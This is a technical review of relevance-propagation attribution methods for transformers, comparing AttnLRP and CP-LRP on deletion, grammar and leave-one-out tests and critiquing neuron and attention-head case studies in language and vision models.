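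AttnLRP has the largest area in all three deletion tests, but some other methods come close or do better on other tests. Gradient-weighted rollout, which weights each block's attention map by its gradients and combines the maps across blocks, matches AttnLRP's accuracy on Flan-T5 and outperforms CP-LRP on Wikipedia. AtMan, which weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect, has a better overlap score than AttnLRP on Mixtral (0.83 against 0.72).

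On the vision transformer, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule. Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raises its score by 3.53, and then switching to AttnLRP adds only 0.13. Two larger vision transformers show the same pattern. The scores for CP-LRP with the ε-rule, CP-LRP with the γ-rule and AttnLRP are 4.96, 6.97 and 7.17 on ViT-L-16, and 4.07, 5.99 and 6.06 on ViT-L-32. The attention rules that distinguish AttnLRP therefore make little difference to these image heatmaps.

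In language models, where both methods use the ε-rule, the attention rules matter more. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and switched one type of component at a time to AttnLRP's rules:

| Rules | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP in attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
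| AttnLRP in attention, gates and expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

Attention accounts for about half of the improvement on LLaMA 2 and less than half on Mixtral. The rest comes from gates and expert routing. Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to these components themselves, so this part of the improvement is measured against a baseline they designed. The table leaves out another possible combination, which would keep CP-LRP's constant attention weights and split relevance equally at the gates.

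All of these tests come from the paper that introduced AttnLRP. The paper tuned several rival methods and gave CP-LRP the γ-rule, which makes the comparison fairer. But it chose the γ values by how well the resulting heatmaps did in deletion tests, so the image results partly measure how well that search worked.

### Earlier evidence for conservative propagation

As described earlier, CP-LRP's relevance scores nearly add up to the model's output. Checking this sum can expose errors in the rules or the code, but a method that spread the output evenly over all tokens would also pass the check.

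Ali and colleagues ran two tests that restore or remove parts of the input, using nine datasets of reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. The first test starts with a blank input, restores the most relevant parts first and measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The second removes the parts with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures how much the output changes from its original value. CP-LRP had the best score on every dataset in both tests.

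Most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847 in the first test. Treating only the attention weights as constants raised this to 0.855, treating only the normalisation divisors as constants raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone slightly lowered the score, from 0.920 to 0.911. AttnLRP shares the normalisation rule, so these results support both methods but are weaker evidence about how to treat attention.

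### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, obtained a very different ranking for vision transformers. They took 1,000 images from each of four datasets and measured how much accuracy fell when they hid the most influential parts first. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer the same size as the one in the 2024 benchmark, AttnLRP scored 38.5 and CP-LRP 33.3. Higher scores are better, and a random order gets 26.5. Gradient-weighted rollout scored 58.2, although it had done clearly worse than AttnLRP in Achtibat and colleagues' test.

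The γ-rule may explain part of the reversal. With the ε-rule, CP-LRP did no better than gradient-weighted rollout in the 2024 benchmark either (2.53 against 2.60), so an LRP heatmap without a well-chosen γ could easily score worse. The two tests also use different metrics, since the accuracy score is based on only one of the two curves.

Scores also depend on how a method is implemented. Mehri and colleagues repaired gradient × input by treating attention weights, normalisation divisors and the gating part of each activation function as constants. In a standard vision transformer, this gives the same rules as CP-LRP with the ε-rule, yet it scored 38.6 while their CP-LRP entry scored 33.3, probably because early CP-LRP code ignored the activation functions in the MLP blocks. Mehri and colleagues were also promoting their own method, whose best version averaged 62.8 over the four datasets,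 compared with 40.6 for AttnLRP.

Arras and colleagues avoided deletions altogether by using grammar as the yardstick. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject, "keys", determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". They collected about 29,000 examples from real text, located each verb's subject with an automatic parser, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. A good method should rank the subject near the top. Their mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second:

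| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit, a method from 2023, splits the output score among the model's blocks and traces the attention blocks' shares back to the input tokens. It does not trace the MLP blocks' shares, so it cannot show which words those blocks were responding to. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights as constants. ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but much worse on the small Llama model. The same methods did better on the larger GPT-2 and Llama models. On BERT, a 2018 model that reads the whole sentence at once, even the size of the gradient alone did about as well as AttnLRP.

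Two of the researchers, Lapuschkin and Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP, which makes the unfavourable GPT-2 result more credible. However, the test penalises a map that correctly shows the model inferring the verb form from another word, such as "these". Scores also depend on the labels, and an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to another verb. That error lowered ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from 0.81 to about 0.60.

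Arras and colleagues also checked whether relevance was positive on the subject and zero or negative everywhere else. All the LRP variants did worse than a coin toss. The researchers concluded that the criterion was wrong, since other words can legitimately support the right verb form. Even so, a method can rank tokens well without anyone having confirmed that the signs of its scores are correct.

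The best rule may vary with the model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests LRP rules separately for each architecture. It ranks genes by their relevance in one set of cells, masks them in other cells, and selects the rules that do best. The scores for CP-LRP's attention rule and AttnLRP's were close, for example 1.198 and 1.283 in one comparison and 1.085 and 0.945 in another.

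### Tests of positional relevance

Bakish and colleagues tested whether adding relevance for token positions improves AttnLRP. They used Ali and colleagues' two measures, the area under the model's output (higher is better) and the squared error relative to the original output (lower is better). In each row, the model restores the most relevant tokens first:

| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | Tokens and positions |
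|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The errors improve more than the areas, which improve only slightly. But when the researchers removed the least relevant tokens from a small Llama model, AttnLRP had a lower error than the combined method, 4.03 against 4.08.

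Positional relevance alone does surprisingly well, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that earlier methods missed an important signal. But their rule always gives a rotary position half of the query's and key's relevance, so a high score may only mean that the token took part in important attention.

The gain also depends on keeping the positional scores of each layer separate and counting only the positive ones. Without this step, the area for LLaMA 2 falls from 0.796 to 0.759, which is worse than AttnLRP's 0.779.

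The image tests used three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. Removing the least relevant pixels first favoured the new method at every size. For explanations of the predicted class, it led by about 2.8 points on the base and small models and 6.3 on the tiny one. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, AttnLRP was ahead in three of six comparisons. The new method leads in all six if the two curves are subtracted, as in the 2024 benchmark, so the improvement is mainly in recognising which pixels don't matter.

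### Leave-one-out effects

A more direct way to measure a token's importance is to remove only that token and see how much the output changes. This is its leave-one-out effect:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

In a purely linear model without biases, an input's LRP relevance equals its leave-one-out effect, because removing the input subtracts exactly what it contributed. You et al. tested how much of this agreement remains in transformers, using BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. For each review, they computed the correlation between the tokens' relevance and their leave-one-out effects, then averaged over the dataset. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match up to scale, and 0 means they are unrelated.

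| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area between curves | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than the other LRP method does on the short SST sentences, but the two are practically tied on IMDB. You et al. suspect that long reviews contain more correlated words, which would make it harder for any method to match the effect of removing one word at a time.

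To find the layers responsible, they treated the attention weights as constants in some layers and used AttnLRP's rules in the rest:

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
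| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and late layers. The SST correlations support this, since changing the rule in layers 7 to 12 gives the whole improvement. Changing layer 10 makes the largest difference of any single layer, raising the correlation to 0.32. On IMDB, however, changing only the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, comes from changing roughly the first seven to nine.

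The experiment also cannot show that the softmax alone caused the old rule's worse results. Treating attention weights as constants removes the softmax rule, but it also sends all of the head's relevance through the values instead of half. The old rule may have done worse because it halved that relevance while leaving the residual connection's share intact. Separating the two causes would require a version that changes only one of them.

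Their theoretical objection is that the product rule makes AttnLRP violate implementation invariance, an axiom that requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. The proof by You and colleagues uses the product 2 · 3 · 4 described earlier. Researchers already knew that LRP could break this axiom when a network's ReLU units were rearranged. The new proof extends the problem to the multiplications in attention.

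They measured the effect by comparing the two multiplication orders in their digit network without a softmax. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients gave identical maps for both orders, as the axiom requires. AttnLRP's two maps correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

### What a defender of AttnLRP can answer

Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for ranking tokens. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict, removing one of them changes nothing. Leave-one-out then gives both words zero, although the verdict depends on them together. You and colleagues' own deletion results fit this objection. AttnLRP's ranking separates important from unimportant words slightly better than leave-one-out's on SST, and about twice as well on IMDB. (The IMDB curves delete blocks of 16 tokens at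 a time, while the leave-one-out effects come from single tokens, which may exaggerate the difference.)

Relevance and leave-one-out effects also measure different things when inputs are multiplied. Setting any factor of 2 · 3 · 4 to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each factor has an effect of 24, and the three effects add up to 72. A method that divides the output into shares can't reproduce those effects, because its shares must add up to 24. An equal three-way split would match their proportions, but AttnLRP doesn't split the output equally when the program multiplies in two steps.

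The axiom is not a reliable guide to quality either. Integrated gradients satisfies it, yet correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37 in the digit network and about zero in BERT, and came last in the deletion tests. The experiment also relied on a regrouping that standard attention does not allow. You and colleagues suspect that other operations in a standard transformer could break the axiom, but they have not tested this.

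BERT is also the only full transformer in their study, and it lacks the gates and expert routing that account for about half of AttnLRP's advantage in newer models. Despite this defence, CP-LRP also beats AttnLRP in the deletion test on IMDB, 6.75 to 6.36, and AttnLRP's reputation rests on that kind of test. On LLaMA 2, with the same type of reviews, AttnLRP's attention rules improved the score from 1.72 to 2.09. The evidence thus favours AttnLRP on the Llama models and leaves the choice open on BERT. The SST areas cannot settle it, because changing the rule in the first layer alone moves the score from 0.98 to 0.79, far more than the difference between the two methods.

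### Unnatural inputs and unseen neurons

LLaMA 2 was not trained on anything like a text with half its embedding vectors set to zero, so its response to one may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires relevance scores to predict the effect of a valid intervention. For masking, valid means that the model was trained on masked text. Most of the deletion tests above do not meet this validity condition.

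Subtracting the two curves helps only if both kinds of deletion do similar damage, and they may not. Deleting the least relevant words first can leave a readable summary, while deleting the most relevant first can leave a string of articles and commas. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the related concern that such tests can penalise a method because its deletions remove more or less information than another method's. It proposes correcting the scores for the expected loss of information.

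An average over thousands of examples also gives little information about any single one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, chose AttnLRP because of its published faithfulness results and used it to study why Qwen3 models failed on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They sought to explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a correct alternative. The attribution maps gave useful clues for some failures but not for others.

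Deletion tests have two more serious gaps for concept relevance propagation. The first is that they use only the order of the scores. In the example with contributions of 5, 2, 1 and 0, a method that reported 100, 2, 1 and 0 would get the same area, so the test cannot confirm that a concept accounts for two-thirds of a prediction.

Removing parts of the input also cannot show whether relevance was divided correctly among hidden units. Suppose one word feeds two neurons, which add 2 and 1 to the output. A method that wrongly gave the neurons relevances of 1 and 2 would still assign the word a total of 3. The input heatmap would be correct, so deleting words could not expose the mistake.

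## Case studies of concept neurons in language models

To check how a method divides relevance among hidden units, researchers have to change those units and observe how the output changes. They had begun doing this with individual MLP neurons in language models before AttnLRP existed.

An MLP neuron works somewhat like an entry in a lookup table: certain token vectors make it fire, and it then writes its output weights to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) therefore described MLP layers as key-value memories, and Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) interpreted the output weights by projecting them onto the vocabulary. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) used the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that express a particular fact. They too chose neurons by attribution, using integrated gradients on BERT. Many neurons do not look like stored facts. Voita, Ferrando and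 Nalmpantis (2023) described some that never fired on their texts, others that detected particular short sequences of tokens, and others that responded to a token's position.

### The ice bear in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5. They gave it the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic", and ran AttnLRP backward from the score for "Arctic". Outside the first three layers, most of the highly relevant neurons were in the middle of the model, including neuron 3948 in layer 17, which stood out.

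In a dataset of Wikipedia summaries, the sentences that activated this neuron most gave January temperatures of about −6 °C, for example, or described how cold the winters get. The neuron's output weights, projected onto the vocabulary, promoted "freezing" (1.07), "Arctic" (0.76), "skiing" (0.55) and "Rudolph" (0.39).

The promoted words are weaker evidence than they seem, because AttnLRP picked the neuron for raising the score for "Arctic", which a neuron can do most directly if its output weights point towards that word. The reference sentences are more independent evidence, since a neuron could raise that score without firing on weather reports.

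For a second text, "Children love to eat sugar and", the model predicted "sweets". The most relevant neuron was number 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words related to candy, temptation and sweetness. The researchers then switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and gave the model the text "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". When they instead amplified neuron 4104 in layer 17, which they describe as encoding dryness, thirst and sand, it continued with "desert".

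This is good evidence that the labels for the sweets and dryness neurons are roughly right, but poor evidence for the relevance scores. A strongly amplified neuron can change the output even if it played little or no part in the original prediction. Suppose "Arctic" leads "candy" by 6 points, and the sweets neuron normally adds 0.05 to the score for "candy". Multiplying the neuron's activation by 200 makes it add 10 instead, which puts "candy" ahead.

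Switching off the cold neuron tests relevance better than the amplification does, because it removes something the model was using. But the candy-store experiment did both at once, and the paper does not report how far the score for "Arctic" fell when only the cold neuron was off. It also omits the amplification factor and any results for control neurons. A random neuron amplified by the same factor might also have displaced "Arctic", though probably not with candy. A neuron chosen for its high activation on the ice bear text would have been another useful control, since the study used activation only to label neurons and did not compare it with relevance.

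Achtibat and colleagues show the ten sentences that most activate each of three further neurons. One neuron responds to transport systems, especially railways, and another to scientific descriptions of plants. The third responds to teachers, but mostly in reports of inappropriate behaviour or sexual misconduct, so the label "teacher" alone would be misleading. The researchers call the neurons remarkably disentangled and leave the question of how disentangled they are to future work.

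The study describes six of the almost 200,000 MLP neurons in Phi-1.5. The ten sentences for each neuron cover only its strongest activations, and the neuron may have other meanings at moderate ones. Even at the strongest activations, the phrases listed for the dryness neuron include "Tamil" alongside "dry spells" and "arid climates". "Tamil" could come from texts about the climate of southern India, or it could reflect a second meaning.

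### Language neurons in LLaMA 2

*CRANE* looks for neurons in LLaMA 2-7b that the model needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. It tests whole sets of neurons and compares them with controls.

An earlier method, LAPE, selects language-specific neurons by activation. It measures how likely each neuron is to fire on text in each language, and classifies a neuron that fires mainly on Vietnamese as a Vietnamese neuron. *CRANE* objects to this criterion because a neuron can fire on every Vietnamese sentence without affecting the model's predictions.

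The relevance-based method uses AttnLRP to compute each MLP neuron's relevance for many texts in each language. For every neuron and language, it then calculates the kurtosis of these relevances, a measure of how far they depend on rare extreme values:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance for a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. A neuron with a relevance of 10 for one text in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one whose relevance is normally distributed around 10 has a kurtosis of 3. After rescaling the values within each layer, the method selects neurons with a high kurtosis in the target language and a low kurtosis in the others.

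This is an odd way to use relevance, because it finds neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few texts rather than the most relevant neurons. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevances by 1,000 leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the method can select a neuron with very little relevance and reject one that contributes strongly to every Vietnamese prediction.

To test the selected neurons, the researchers set their outputs to zero and gave the model multiple-choice exams: MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and the Vietnamese part of Belebele. As controls, they used neurons selected by LAPE and the same number of random neurons from the same parts of the model. With all neurons working, the model scored 45.8% in English, 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese. The table shows how many percentage points it lost:

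| Neurons switched off | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, by relevance | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Chinese, by relevance | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| English, by activation | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Chinese, by activation | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Vietnamese, by activation | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Random, control for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
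| Random, control for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, control for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Switching off the neurons selected by activation hardly affected scores on these exams, and in most cases it did less harm than switching off random neurons. Switching off LAPE's Vietnamese neurons even raised the Vietnamese score by about one point. Switching off the English and Vietnamese neurons selected by relevance lowered scores far more than either control did.

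Switching off one language's neurons also lowered scores in other languages, so the damage alone does not show that the neurons are specialised. All three exams offer four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. Without the English neurons, the model lost just over half of its margin above guessing in English (11.0 of 20.8 points), about two-thirds in Chinese and about three-quarters in Vietnamese. By this measure, the English neurons mattered least for English. The Vietnamese neurons fit their label better, since switching them off reduced the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, slightly below guessing, but the model also lost half of its margin in English.

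The Chinese neurons failed the test. Switching them off hurt Chinese less than either of the other languages, and it cost the model only half as many points in Chinese as switching off random neurons. *CRANE* summarises each result in a single score that combines two quantities:

precision = target loss / (target loss + largest loss in another language)

recall = target loss / original score

For the Vietnamese neurons, precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.47. The English neurons score 0.33. The Chinese neurons score 0.08 and their random control scores 0.15, which contradicts the paper's statement that its method beat both baselines in every setting.

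The researchers also asked the model open questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10. The unmodified model scored only 1.9 in Vietnamese, so that score could not fall much. Switching off its Vietnamese neurons lowered English more (from 3.2 to 2.1) than Vietnamese (to 1.7). The results are clearer for the chat version of LLaMA 2, which answers much better. The researchers switched off the same neurons in that version. Without the Vietnamese neurons, its Vietnamese score fell from 7.0 to 4.9, its Chinese score from 6.8 to 5.5, and its English score only from 8.0 to 7.9. Without the English neurons, Vietnamese again fell more (from 7.0 to 3.2) than English (from 8.0 to 5.9). The chat model experiment had no random control.

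The evidence for language-specific neurons is decent for Vietnamese and weak for English and Chinese. The paper describes the neurons as selective but not exclusive. It does not report how many neurons were switched off, or how much the relevance-based and activation-based sets overlapped.

### Attention heads that read and heads that remember

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) applied AttnLRP to attention heads instead of neurons. They wanted to know which heads help a language model copy an answer from the prompt and which help it recall one from training. For example, if a passage says that Mike Tyson was a firefighter and the question asks what he has worked as, the model can copy "firefighter" from the passage or recall "boxer" from its training.

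They analysed three models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Gemma 2. In the open-book condition, each question came with a passage altered to contain a false answer, and they explained the false answer, since the model could only have got it from the passage. In the closed-book condition, there was no passage, and they explained correct answers only. A head's score is the difference between its average relevance in the two conditions:

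D = average R(false answer, open book) − average R(correct answer, closed book)

The 100 heads with the highest scores are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads, because they rely on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each and Gemma has 672.

R sums only the positive relevances in a head's output, over all tokens. The researchers found that this separated the two groups more clearly, but R is no longer the head's share of the prediction. For example, a head with relevances of 5 and −5 gets an R of 5 instead of 0. Because positive values cannot cancel, R may also be higher for longer texts, and open-book texts are longer.

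Despite this, tests supported the choice of heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues switched off in-context heads in Llama 3.1 for open-book questions and parametric heads for closed-book ones, then measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's response. Switching off the top 20 heads reduced recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and condition, and switching off all 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%. Switching off random heads made hardly any difference. The researchers had selected the heads on NQ-Swap, but the effect carried over to TriviaQA, so the ranking was not specific to NQ-Swap.

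Switching off 20 in-context heads chosen by relevance did about as much damage as switching off 100 chosen by an older method that uses only attention weights. One reason may be that many heads attend heavily to the first token whatever the text contains, so a large attention weight does not necessarily mean that the head contributes to the answer. The attention method also cannot find parametric heads, because it selects heads that attend to the answer in the passage.

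The two groups of heads are not entirely separate. Removing in-context heads also made closed-book answers noticeably worse, even though there was no passage, and the researchers suspected that some of these heads process the question. By contrast, removing parametric heads barely affected open-book answers, and slightly improved them when the passages were altered, perhaps because the model relied more on the passage.

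A head's relevance on a token is the sum of the positive relevance of its attention weights to that token. This calculation requires AttnLRP, since CP-LRP assigns no relevance to attention weights. Heads with the most relevance on the question are classed as task heads, and those with the most on the answer in the passage as retrieval heads. In Llama 3.1, relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers and relevance on the answer peaked in later layers.

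They then tested whether each group does what its name suggests, using short biographies of 4,255 notable people:

- For task heads, they saved the heads' outputs while the model read a question such as "At which date was he born?" after one biography. They then inserted these outputs while the model read another person's biography with no question, and checked whether it answered the missing question.
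- For parametric heads, they saved the outputs for an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. After "John Backus was born in", Llama gave Helena Bonham Carter's occupation as "computer scientist", which was Backus's.
- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it, to see whether the model would copy the title.

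The table shows recall for the selected heads, with random heads in brackets:

| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8 (18.0) | 38.8 (6.7) | 93.5 (15.9) |
| Mistral v0.3 | 88.5 (9.5) | 44.0 (13.0) | 97.0 (8.6) |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0 (7.5) | 34.8 (6.8) | 87.4 (3.9) |

These interventions are as strong as the one in Phi-1.5. The researchers doubled or tripled the task heads' outputs and multiplied the retrieval heads' attention scores for the poem title by 1,000. But here they also intervened on random heads in a comparable way, so the strength of the interventions alone cannot explain the results. The evidence is weakest for the parametric heads, because they transferred the first person's details less than half the time.

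The ordinary AttnLRP heatmap over the input was at least as informative as the retrieval heads. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the retrieval heads' outputs and used it to combine the heads' attention maps. The combined map pointed to the right token in the passage for 97% of answers in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. AttnLRP's heatmap did so for 98%, 99% and 96%, but requires an extra backward pass.

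Kahardipraja and colleagues left out MLP neurons, so they do not know how the attention heads work together with knowledge neurons. This matters for understanding where a model stores facts. Achtibat and colleagues cite research that places factual knowledge in MLP neurons, separate from attention, but the parametric heads suggest that some of it passes through attention or is stored there.

### From single neurons to sets

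The cold neuron in Phi-1.5 shows that a single neuron can represent a recognisable concept. It does not show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose examples that were easy to interpret. The GPT-2 XL experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4's descriptions rarely predicted a neuron's activations well, suggests that such neurons may be rare.

A case study also doesn't show that a concept has only one location. Switching off the cold neuron would leave any other neurons for cold active, and these might support "Arctic" too. In the test of task heads, Gemma answered the missing question about the date of birth 99% of the time with the full set of 40 heads. With only those that were also among its 100 strongest in-context heads, it did so 22% of the time. For the question about the place of birth, the same restriction made almost no difference (83% against 82%). A function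 can therefore be spread more widely for one question than for a similar one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used relevance to select sets of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their rules treat attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and split relevance equally at the gates, as AttnLRP does. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to account for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". This is very few for a model of this size, but many more than a single neuron for "plural". Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state capital. They found small sets of neurons for the individual steps, and changing the activations of these sets changed the answer.

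Relevance is also less reliable for predicting what happens when someone amplifies a neuron. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied individual entries of the attention heads' outputs in Llama 3.2 3B, and they call these entries neurons too. They ranked each one by its LRP-modified gradient multiplied by the difference in its activation between texts with ten worked examples of a task and texts with none. For English-to-French translation, they amplified neurons from the 16 with the highest predicted benefit, and some lowered the score of the correct French word. The effects did not grow in proportion to the amplification, and neurons in different layers influenced each other, so the best strength for one neuron depended on the strength used for another.

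Ernst and colleagues therefore used the relevance ranking only as a starting point and repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 neurons was usually enough to make the model perform the task without examples. When they changed only a few neurons, sets spread over several layers worked clearly better than sets from a single layer.

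## Studies of concepts in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Head-CRP*, a set of slides that extends CRP to vision transformers, uses a small one. The model divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds a class token, for a total of 197 tokens. Each token's vector has 384 entries, and the model has 12 pairs of attention and MLP blocks, with six heads in each attention block.

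The class token does not represent any part of the image. It gathers information from the patches through attention, and the model computes the class scores from its final vector. In the last MLP block, only neurons at the class token can therefore receive relevance, just as only those at the final token can in a language model. Such a neuron has no location in the image, so the conditional map has to trace its evidence back through attention. (Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, and there a neuron can receive relevance at every patch.)

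LRP can also trace relevance one step further back in images than in text, to individual pixels. A patch's initial vector comes from a linear layer applied to the patch's 768 colour values, and LRP can pass relevance back through that layer. In text, relevance stops at the word because the word's initial vector comes from a lookup table. Methods that combine attention maps produce only one value per patch, so their heatmaps look like checkerboards.

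### Noise in the backward pass

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise that the ε-rule produces in vision transformers to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of networks with many layers change almost at random between very similar inputs. Depth alone cannot explain why language models are less affected, since LLaMA 2-7b has 32 pairs of blocks and ViT-B-16 has only 12. The remaining explanation is their untested conjecture about discrete tokens, mentioned earlier.

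The γ-rule reduces this noise. Changing γ changes how every linear layer outside attention divides its relevance, so it affects the scores of neurons as well as pixels. But the search for γ used only the input heatmaps to compare values, and the best value for ranking patches may not be the best for ranking neurons.

### Relevance for hidden units

Achtibat and colleagues studied individual neurons only in a language model. Later work takes relevance propagation to the hidden units of vision transformers.

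*Head-CRP* attributes the prediction to the residual stream, from the initial patch vectors to the output of the last block, and treats concept extraction as a separate step. A step of this kind is needed because the stream has almost no natural axes.

*Concept-based explanation of gene expression prediction from H&E images* (Muench, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026) combines relevance propagation with concept discovery in medical imaging. The models predict which genes are active at each place in a tissue sample, using only a photograph of the tissue stained with the two standard dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The researchers object that explanations of vision transformers rarely go beyond heatmaps, which do not show how tissue structure contributes to the prediction. These models predict a level of gene activity instead of a class score, but relevance propagation can divide either output among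 concepts.

### SemanticLens

A relevance score for a neuron is useful only to someone who knows what the neuron encodes, and nobody can look through reference samples for every neuron in a large model. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* automates this work in three steps:

1. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, usually 30 for ImageNet models. It uses CRP to find the part of each image that the neuron responds to and crops away the rest.
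2. A multimodal model such as CLIP turns each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the neuron's meaning.
3. CRP computes how relevant the neuron is to each prediction.

CLIP also turns text into vectors in the same space, so a user can search for neurons by typing a phrase. The score of a neuron for a query is

score = similarity(neuron, query) − similarity(neuron, empty text)

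If a neuron's vector has a similarity of 0.27 with "palm tree" and 0.21 with an empty prompt, its score for "palm tree" is the difference, 0.06. The method labels each neuron with the highest-scoring phrase from a list, or with no phrase if all the scores are too low. The same vectors make it possible to compare neurons in different layers or different models.

The searches, audits and medical tests in the paper all use convolutional networks. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the researchers used relevance to select the neurons that mattered for the class "ox", then compared the neurons' vectors with lists of valid and irrelevant concepts. Some neurons responded to horns or fur, but others to palm trees, carts, watermarks and Indian people. To check the finding, they generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, without an ox. The network ranked "ox" among its five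 most likely classes for over half of them. Pictures with only one of the three concepts were much easier to tell from real oxen.

This is a good use of relevance because it led to a testable prediction about the network's behaviour. The transformer results do not include a comparable test.

For vision transformers, the paper compares only how easy the units are to interpret. It measures clarity, the average similarity between a unit's reference images, in three vision transformers and several convolutional networks. The ResNets had clearer units than the transformers, a result shown in a chart without exact scores for the transformers. The paper suggests that the ReLU is responsible, because it ties a high activation to one pattern, whereas a unit without a ReLU can carry several overlapping signals.

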